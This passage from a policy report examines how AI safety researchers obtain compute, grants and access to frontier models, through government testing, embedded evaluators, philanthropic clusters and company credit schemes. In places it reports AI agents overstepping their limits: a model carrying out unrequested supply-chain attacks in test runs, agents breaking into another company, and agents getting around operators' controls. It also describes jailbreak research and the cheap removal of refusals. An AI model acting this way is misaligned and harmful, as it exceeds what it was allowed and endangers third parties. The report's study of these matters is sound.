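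A larger cash grant could also pay for cloud computing from the first day, and the team could choose its own supplier. Cloud credits are usually set in money, so like cash, and unlike an allocation of GPU-hours, they buy less computing when prices rise. Credits still have an advantage over a grant paid in arrears, and a funder may be able to get them donated.

The other argument for bundling is that a safety funder's experts can ask whether an experiment addresses an important question and whether it needs a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas reviewers in AIRR's open access call could come from any field. UK AISI's sponsors could raise these questions before the final application, while the team still had time to change its design.

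But when awards are bundled, the same few people decide on both salaries and compute, so a team they reject loses both. When the awards are separate, a group that fails to win a safety grant can still apply for computing time and use its existing staff, or apply for time on another machine if its compute request is rejected. Expert review makes bundled awards better matched to the field's needs as the experts see them, but bundling also makes a mistaken rejection more harmful.

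### Who narrows the questions

Any call for research favours some questions over others. When it introduced the Alignment Project on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers, UK AISI said it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". A researcher whose subject the institute considers well covered would start at a disadvantage. UK AISI would answer that a public funder should fill gaps left by others. It also accepted proposals outside its listed priorities and had no preference between theory and experiment. The awards were still varied, as the five projects described above range from economics to the mathematics of training.

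The circle of advisers is still fairly small. Bengio, whose non-profit received one of the grants, is among the experts who guide the programme's research focus, according to UK AISI. A separate panel and selection board make the funding decisions, and UK AISI requires reviewers to consider conflicts of interest. These safeguards address favouritism towards particular applicants more than they address assumptions that advisers and applicants may share.

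AI Forge gives researchers less freedom. Each proposal must address one of the 15 challenges, and a university with strong groups in several areas can enter only one of them in each cycle. In the challenge on systems that keep learning, DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks, and asks researchers to make it secure. A team that suspects such systems are too dangerous for military use could contribute evidence, but it would be arguing against the premise of the call. DARPA can reply that its challenges cover problems that companies neglect because they offer no immediate profit, and that it will revise the challenges twice a year.

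Company sponsorship raises a further worry, because companies have an interest in which of their products' faults outsiders study. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS also support the programme, and UK AISI allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects and would only allow more of the approved teams to receive money, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing gives some support to this claim, because UK AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025 and announced OpenAI as a partner only in February 2026, together with the winners. There is no similar evidence from timing for Anthropic and AWS, which had supported the programme from the start.

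The AI Forge list gives mixed evidence of company influence. DARPA tells companies that taking part lets them help shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified and "leverage the brainpower" of university researchers. It also limits the programme to "pre-competitive" problems, which may exclude questions that companies consider commercially sensitive. But the challenge on tracing failures without access to internals would help customers hold their suppliers responsible, so it probably would not appear on a list written purely for the companies' benefit.

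How much this narrowing matters depends on researchers' alternatives. AIRR and NAIRR have no separate category for safety, so a call limited to certain safety questions still adds to what the field can do, provided it does not replace more open funding. The restriction would do more harm if such a call became the only way to obtain both staff and a large amount of compute. In the autumn of 2026, a British university could not lead an application to either programme, because the Alignment Project was closed and AI Forge accepts lead applications only from American institutions.

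## Government access to models before release

Grants and compute allocations do not give researchers access to unreleased models. Governments have obtained such access, but for their own testers. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), both test new models before release. US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Companies give both bodies access voluntarily, under mostly confidential terms.

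### From promises to agreements

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The next month, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with outside experts. At the AI Safety Summit that November, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing models before and after release. None of these first commitments specified how long before release testers would get a model or what they could do with it.

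The United States made its first agreements with individual companies on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, wrote that the memoranda were not legally binding, so a company that withheld a model would presumably face no legal penalty.

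On 5 May 2026 the government added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match Trump's AI Action Plan and directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. NIST had presented the agreements in 2024 as research on AI safety, but in 2026 it presented them as national security testing that would also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Many tests fit both descriptions, since a model that helps with cyberattacks or weapons is both a safety problem and a security problem, but a study of sycophancy fits safety research much better than national security testing.

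NIST's two announcements give the outline of the terms but leave out most of what an academic would want to know:

| Subject | What NIST has announced | What it has left out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests before release and afterwards | How early testers get a model, and for how long |
| Depth | Versions with reduced or removed safeguards, supplied "frequently" | Whether testers can examine activations or parameters |
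| Setting | Support for tests in classified environments | Which tests take place there |
| People | Evaluators from across government | Whether university researchers can take part |
| Results | Information-sharing, and voluntary improvements to products | What the government may publish, and whether a company can object |

A university would find classified settings and reduced safeguards the hardest terms to match. Testers must use a classified system to check a model's answers against secret weapons data. Few companies would want to give many outsiders a version of a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

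By May 2026, US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if the count began with the 2024 agreements. NIST's count includes unreleased models, but it may also include tests done after release, because the agreements provide for both. NIST did not list the models, so outsiders cannot work out how many evaluations took place early enough to affect a launch, or how many led to a public report.

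OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. A tester with both can look for problems while there is time to fix them, then check whether the fixes reached the version about to be released. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Governments added testers with security clearances and funding from outside the industry to this existing practice.

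On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It could strengthen the company agreements, replace parts of them or merely describe current practice. US CAISI has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

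### Britain's place in the queue

UK AISI also depends on voluntary cooperation, mostly from companies based in another country. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

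Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. Mint and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered the letter. An American official told Politico that the United States had applied the policy to every new frontier model. If that is right, Astra went to American testers first and still reached Britain before its launch, so the policy can delay British access without preventing it. A delay can still do harm, because waiting for the Americans could shorten an already short testing period.

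The American government has also restricted access by nationality. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. A university would find such a rule hard to apply, because many American computing laboratories depend on doctoral students from abroad. A government institute can limit its hiring to people with the required citizenship or clearance.

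### What early access makes measurable

In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. In one test, the American institute gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges, each of which required finding a hidden piece of text in a practice system. The model solved 18 (45 per cent), a fairly small lead over the best comparison model, which solved 14 (35 per cent). OpenAI had released o1 about two weeks before the report came out, so by then a university could have repeated this test with an ordinary API account. The institutes' main advantage was that they could test the model earlier.

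UK AISI's later tests are harder to repeat. In April 2026 it reported results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. The model completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. This shows that the model can carry out such an attack, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulation may also be easier to attack than a real network, where staff can notice an intruder and respond. Still, even one complete takeover is useful information for a company deciding who should have the model.

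The tests of GPT-6 Astra measured behaviour as well as ability. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, UK AISI gave tasks to the pre-release model in a fully simulated environment and recorded whether it attacked systems outside the task. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or a supplier that the target trusts. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, The Next Web reported in September 2026.

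These percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, though other totals fit them too. If each model had 48 runs and the two behaved alike, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than once in a hundred comparisons. The result probably reflects a real difference, at least in this environment. It does not show how often customers would see such attacks, because the public version has filters and most customers set different tasks.

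An academic using the public version could not have told whether Astra had stayed within its task or a filter had stopped it. Reduced safeguards mattered more than early access for this test, because a university could have learned much the same after the launch if OpenAI had supplied the version without filters.

### Routes from government to universities

Secondment is the most direct way for an academic to work with an unreleased model. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director of the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, and his Oxford colleague Christopher Summerfield later became a research director at UK AISI. A seconded researcher can help choose the tests and see the raw results. Students and colleagues at the university see only what the institute and the company allow the researcher to share. The researcher may also have to leave work unfinished when the secondment ends.

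Contracts and research agreements can involve a whole organisation. In February 2025, US CAISI made an agreement with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. The agreement's first product was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful ends, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. On average, they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. The models also usually answered questions that they had identified as potentially dual-use.

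Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents outside chemists from checking whether the questions are realistic or whether the expert ratings of danger make sense. A university could presumably sign a similar agreement and build a test with the government, but academics without an agreement get only the scores.

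Joint papers are another route to unreleased models, although they do not always depend on privileged access. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), by researchers from UK AISI and Oxford, found that AI systems beat champion debaters at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A study like this needs money for participants, experts to compete against, and a model that writes persuasive text, which an ordinary API can provide. The paper is good evidence that UK AISI works with academics, but much weaker evidence that this gives them access to unreleased models.

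UK AISI reaches far more people through Inspect, a free software package for building and running evaluations that it released in May 2024. A research group can use Inspect to give a model a task and tools such as a web browser, then score the result. It works with open-weight models and with models available through a company's API. Groups that use the same software can compare their results more easily and spend less time on engineering. Inspect does not include the institute's sensitive test questions or give groups access to any model they could not already use.

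Some of what government testers learn reaches universities as advice. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The practices drew on US CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov, and a working group of NIST's AI consortium commented on them. Universities that train agents can follow the practices, but researchers who want to know how often such incidents occur, or in which models, need the underlying records.

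### Whether government tests can replace academic ones

Supporters of government access can argue that academics don't need these models themselves. The public needs somebody competent and independent of the developer to test a dangerous model before launch, and one or two secure institutes can do this with less risk than fifty university laboratories. Each additional group with a reduced-safeguard copy could leak or misuse it. The institutes also hire academics, and a published result is free to everyone. A political scientist or a network engineer can use the Astra figures without access to the model.

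This argument depends on the institutes publishing their work. US CAISI's more than 40 evaluations are of little use to a researcher who cannot find out what the tests measured. The institutes also choose the questions, and they naturally favour cyberattacks, weapons and other threats to the state. A psychologist who wants to know whether an unreleased model encourages delusions in vulnerable users has no obvious way to get them to test for this. UK AISI has broader interests than the American agreements suggest, as the persuasion study shows, but it still decides what to study.

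Tests done before release are also hard to replicate. Only OpenAI, UK AISI and perhaps the American government can rerun the Astra test on the version that UK AISI used, whereas critics of a university's study of an open-weight model can download the model and try again. The British and American governments can check each other's work, as they did in 2024, but the White House's request may delay such checks and make them less frequent.

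How well government access replaces academic access therefore depends on the question. If the question is how dangerous a model is on the day of its launch, a well-designed government test with published results is a reasonable substitute, and probably better than most universities could produce. It is a poor substitute if the question is why a model behaves as it does. Explaining the jump from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent, for example, would take a long series of further experiments. Researchers would want to vary the instructions, compare checkpoints to find when the behaviour appeared, and examine activations in the runs where Astra attacked and those where it did not. Academics cannot do this with only the published percentages.

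Governments could close part of the gap in access between their own staff and outside researchers without giving every university a copy of a model. UK AISI could let outside researchers propose experiments for its staff to run, or admit a few visitors to its premises after each launch, once the deadline has passed. Either would require the developer's agreement. Without such an arrangement, pre-release access mainly adds to the state's own capacity, much as UK AISI's guaranteed compute does.

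### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to give outside evaluators of their own choosing deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September in an essay on slowing the pace of AI development, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They can observe a model during training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Embedding could therefore reveal much more than most government testing, which examines a model that the company has chosen to supply.

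On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the accord as a reason for their new programmes. Their accounts describe its demands in terms of assessment and do not mention access for research in general.

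The first arrangements differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with company hardware, office space and employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow, at the lowest of three tiers |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations, safeguards and alignment | At an early stage, and more limited than METR's |
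| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training data |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring data from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; selected models, tests and results |
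| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, for interpretability work |

Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. In the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) made the stronger claim that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators.

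METR's experience was more mixed. On 5 November, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers would want to see it for themselves.

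OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each project needs, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also supplies Apollo Research and Transluce with the compute for independent tests, so these two groups get both model access and the kind of in-kind support that public programmes offer.

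The programme gives outsiders more time than they had before. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days, while six people from Apollo working full-time for four months would provide about 520. Because the visit was short, the researchers had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. A longer stay should reduce that problem.

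Many safety researchers still thought OpenAI fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might well stay quiet. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

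Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concluded that the assessments do not look independent, because the company controls much of what assessors see and often approves the members of their teams. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Both criticisms fairly describe the first phase, but they count less against the projects' scientific value. For example, Apollo can test whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, which no outsider could study properly through an API.

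The agreements also protect some unfavourable findings. Apollo plans two public reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not ask it to remove a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has negotiated its own conditions, set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

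### Universities and the embedded programmes

By late November 2026 neither company had named a university as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, but it named only Hugging Face in its October statement. Academics may still benefit from the published reports, and some could join an evaluator's staff, as others have joined UK AISI. These indirect benefits may be limited. Goodfire's project, for example, gives outside interpretability researchers access to the internals of a leading closed model, which academics have wanted for years, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

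New funding may allow more organizations to evaluate models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year, about 11 times the Alignment Project's total funding of £27 million. Neither company has broken the figure down, and much of it could go on Accenture's own staff and systems. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, so universities could still bid for a part in it.

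Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. A professor on sabbatical, paid by a university, could meet that condition more easily than a firm that depends on evaluation fees, and could also have time for a placement as long as Apollo's. A doctoral student would face a much greater risk, because the company might redact the main evidence for the thesis.

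## Compute and model credits from philanthropies and companies

Philanthropies can now supply researchers with compute as well as salaries, although the amounts of compute are small compared with a national supercomputer. This weakens one argument for public programmes, which is that philanthropies can rarely supply compute or frontier models (the most capable ones of the day). Whether they can supply model access depends on what the researcher wants to do. A donor can pay for queries to a model that is on sale, but only the developer can let someone test an unreleased model or look inside a closed one.

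### Philanthropic compute

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gives machine learning safety researchers free access to a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs. The cluster consists of 32 eight-GPU machines in Oracle's cloud, according to the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*, and a dedicated team helps its users. The center does not name a funder in its account of the project.

Professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich have used the cluster. One team of users found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another tested how trustworthy GPT models were, and won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A third showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 on harmful instructions to below 1 per cent. The Center for AI Safety does not say how much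 computing each project used, and some may have needed little. Still, these projects show that a modest cluster can support influential work on safeguards.

Isambard-AI has about 21 times as many GPUs, and they are newer. If an H100 does the work of two A100s, as one of the sample NAIRR requests assumed, the centre's cluster is equivalent to 128 H100s:

128 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 1.12 million H100-hours a year

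That is less than the 1.4 million GPU-hours that a single project could win in Britain's 2026 open access call, and the whole cluster is equivalent to a little over 2 per cent of Isambard-AI. However, the centre built its cluster for safety research, while AIRR reserves nothing for safety researchers outside government.

The cluster suits fine-tuning and interpretability better than training from scratch. Jobs can run for at most 48 hours unless staff approve a longer one, and the scheduler gives low priority to jobs that need many GPUs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form*. Training one model in an experiment like the one in *Alignment Pretraining* would take nearly five days on all 256 GPUs. A team would need an exception, or would have to stop and restart the run several times while other users waited.

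Few new researchers can get access to the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster. In April 2025 its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed to everyone, and the centre explained there that the form was mainly for professors because capacity was limited. By September the centre was accepting new outside users only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

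Schmidt Sciences now runs the closest philanthropic equivalent to the Alignment Project. Its first AI safety programme had $10 million, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and supported 27 projects, or about $370,000 each. It also provided computing time from the Center for AI Safety and API access from OpenAI. In its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, the foundation let applicants choose between money for compute and time on its own machines, and also offered API credits and help from software engineers. A smaller Schmidt call on detecting deception in language models offered the same choice, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*).

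The trustworthy AI grants could reach $5 million or more, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. A team that spent $2 million of a $5 million grant on cloud computing could rent about 335,000 H100-hours at Amazon's October 2026 price. That would be enough to run the three-model experiment seven times, with $3 million left for staff. Few safety researchers will win grants this large, but those who do will not need a government machine for most purposes.

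Ordinary philanthropic grants can pay for cloud time too. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. It named 23 recipients but did not list compute and salaries separately.

Four of those recipients, David Bau, David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Chelsea Finn, have also written papers that used the Center for AI Safety's cluster. They seem to have combined money from one donor with GPUs from another.

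### The companies' access schemes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give researchers free API credits. The terms in the table come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the programme's application page as of August 2026, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), and a June 2026 copy of Google's page (Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt*, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
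|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | Usually $1,000; more in rare cases | Not stated; includes higher rate limits |
| Who can apply | Researchers at universities and other research organisations, and non-profits that do research | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Faculty, staff and doctoral students at academic institutions |
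| Subjects | Responsible deployment, risks and social effects | AI safety and alignment only | Any science; safety evaluations are among the favoured areas |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | No | Not mentioned |
| Reduced-safeguard versions | No; public models only | No; standard models only | Not mentioned |
| Internals | No | No | No |
| Limits on testing | Usual policies apply; researchers can appeal against a ban | Usual policies apply, with no exemption for attacks on safeguards | Google can withdraw access at its discretion |
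| Publication | Applicants must read a sharing and publication policy | No terms stated | No terms stated |
| Decisions | Every three months | Monthly | Monthly |

A thousand dollars is enough for a pilot study. At the GPT-4o prices in the NAIRR sample, a team could send 10,000 prompts about 14 times each, assuming exchanges of average length. Running the same test on a dozen versions of the model would cost about $12,000. OpenAI donated $1 million in safety credits through NAIRR, equal to a thousand of its own $1,000 awards.

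These awards also take time to arrive. An applicant who has just missed one of OpenAI's quarterly reviews could wait more than four months for the credits. Anthropic reviews applications more often but sometimes receives thousands in a week. It does not reply to unsuccessful applicants, so they cannot tell whether the problem was their method, their topic or the competition.

OpenAI lists how its models work "mechanistically" among its interests, but a team studying that question would need an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on NDIF, rather than API credits.

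Google's terms may have become less generous. In October 2025, its page *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* listed fine-tuning and token probabilities among the ways to study Gemini. The June 2026 copy mentions neither. This is weak evidence that Google withdrew them, since it may still offer them elsewhere, but applicants should check before they design an experiment that needs either.

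OpenAI has been more generous to scientists who use its models as a tool. In July 2026 it announced free access to ChatGPT's advanced features for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, as part of a $250 million initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Safety researchers at these universities could also benefit, but free ChatGPT accounts are a poor substitute for API credits in safety evaluations, which need thousands of automated queries under fixed settings.

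### What only a developer can grant

Philanthropies can pay for everything in the companies' standard schemes. If OpenAI rejects an application for $1,000 of credits, a foundation can give the researcher $1,000 to run the same experiment. A foundation cannot buy the internals of a closed model or a copy with its safeguards removed, because companies do not sell them to researchers.

Schmidt Sciences is the best test of how much influence a donor has, since it is rich, well connected and already works with OpenAI. It obtained API access for its first 27 projects, and its 2026 funding calls promise API credits. None of these offers includes access to model internals or unreleased models. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* observes that leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, and gives this as a reason to support academics.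 When OpenAI announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it similarly wrote that independent researchers often find it hard to pursue research that depends on frontier models and a great deal of compute.

Some independent evaluators have obtained deeper access. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, and Apollo Research can study selected OpenAI checkpoints. A foundation that pays such a group's staff helps make the research possible, and independent funding matters because Anthropic wants evaluators who do not depend on it financially. But the access comes from agreements between these groups and the companies, so a donor cannot transfer it to a university grantee, and it ends if the company declines to renew. There is no good evidence that a philanthropy has itself secured such access for its grantees.

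Researchers who work with a company's own staff do not necessarily get access to its non-public models. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows programme since early 2025, with funding and mentors from the company, and over 65 per cent have published work from it. Yet when Anthropic invited applications for the 2026 cohorts, it said fellows would mainly use outside resources such as open-source models and public APIs. The programme shows that people can do useful safety research with good supervision and ordinary access.

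Anthropic gave selected researchers access to Claude from 2022, before the model was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. It now reserves non-public models for a very small number of testing partnerships. The company says it does this to protect the safety and integrity of its systems and to keep a free programme with so many applicants sustainable.

Both reasons have some force. The Llama 2 study from the Center for AI Safety's cluster shows how cheaply someone with deep access can remove a model's safeguards, and a company that sent such copies to hundreds of laboratories would probably lose track of one. The volume of applications explains the small awards and the lack of replies, but not why a few dozen established groups, vetted by someone else, could not have more. Anthropic's concern for safety would then be the only reason left to refuse them, and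 it is a much stronger reason to withhold a copy without safeguards than to deny permission to attack the public version.

### The dependence objection

Researchers who rely on a company's credits may avoid work that the company would dislike. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) raised this concern early, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended an artist who investigated whether its image generator plagiarised pictures. Suspended users got no refunds, and the losses soon came to hundreds of dollars.

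According to Longpre and colleagues, fear of suspension also gave researchers reason to study milder attacks rather than more dangerous ones, and text rather than images or models that use tools. Many researchers also believed that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants get into the company's programmes.

The 23 authors drew this evidence from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They did not count how many projects changed or how often well-connected applicants succeeded. They also acknowledged that their sample could understate the problem because it left out people who had avoided safety research, perhaps from fear of legal trouble.

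Some evidence counts against this objection. Longpre and colleagues themselves found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and they cited many attacks on commercial models that outsiders had published. Several papers from the Center for AI Safety's cluster were also unflattering to OpenAI. However, published criticism cannot show what researchers chose not to do. A better test would compare the later work of applicants whom Anthropic or OpenAI narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, though only the companies have the records to do this. The objection would be much stronger if the accepted applicants published fewer critical results about their sponsor.

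The small size of the awards suggests that losing credits is a lesser concern than losing an account. Few professors would abandon a good idea to protect $1,000 in credits. An account is harder to replace, and a team that pays its own bills can lose one as easily as a team with free credits. Philanthropic money therefore means researchers don't have to rely on a company's free credits, but they still need its permission to use its models.

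Researchers are likely to depend most on a company when the access it offers is hardest to get. A researcher who wants to attack Claude without risking losing their account can seek an exemption, but Anthropic considers exemptions only for people who already collaborate closely with one of its employees, and the employee must start the request. Someone who relies on that relationship has more to lose by offending the company than someone who has won a small credit award. The rule also favours researchers with contacts, as Longpre and colleagues had warned.

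Some foundation money also comes with these ties. The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million for safety research and evaluation, and its supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who helped discover the automatic attack on GPT-4, later joined OpenAI's board and won a grant in the Schmidt programme for which OpenAI supplied API access. His career is a counterexample to the idea that embarrassing a company shuts a researcher out, but it also shows how closely companies, donors and academics are connected in this field.

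### Legal protection for outside testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies adopt a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who test their systems in good faith. Its legal part would stop a company from suing these researchers under American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copyright protections. Its technical part would stop the company from closing their accounts, or at least give them a transparent way to appeal.

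In return, researchers would follow rules like those in computer security. They would test only permitted systems, protect other people's data, promptly report what they found, and keep harmful details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers would still face prosecution for crimes such as generating illegal images.

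The technical part is harder because an attack by a researcher looks much like an attack by a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or NAIRR could vet researchers and issue keys for the companies' APIs, and that each institution would be responsible for any misuse traced to its keys. This would relieve companies of much of the work that Anthropic finds unsustainable, but Longpre and colleagues recognised that it would fail if companies accepted only a few friendly institutions.

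In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre urged American policymakers to support protections for AI safety research. They pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

Companies have adopted more of the legal part than the technical part. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Adopters agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support researchers who face third-party claims. According to CyberScoop, the framework covers unintended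 behaviour as well as ordinary security flaws. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but names no organisation that had adopted the terms, so their effect on the main developers is uncertain.

Companies have also expanded their bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 that covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, but OpenAI accepts some of those in a separate private programme on biological risks. In July, OpenAI doubled that programme's reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its entire biosafety challenge. Anthropic directs jailbreak researchers who have no exemption to its own bounty.

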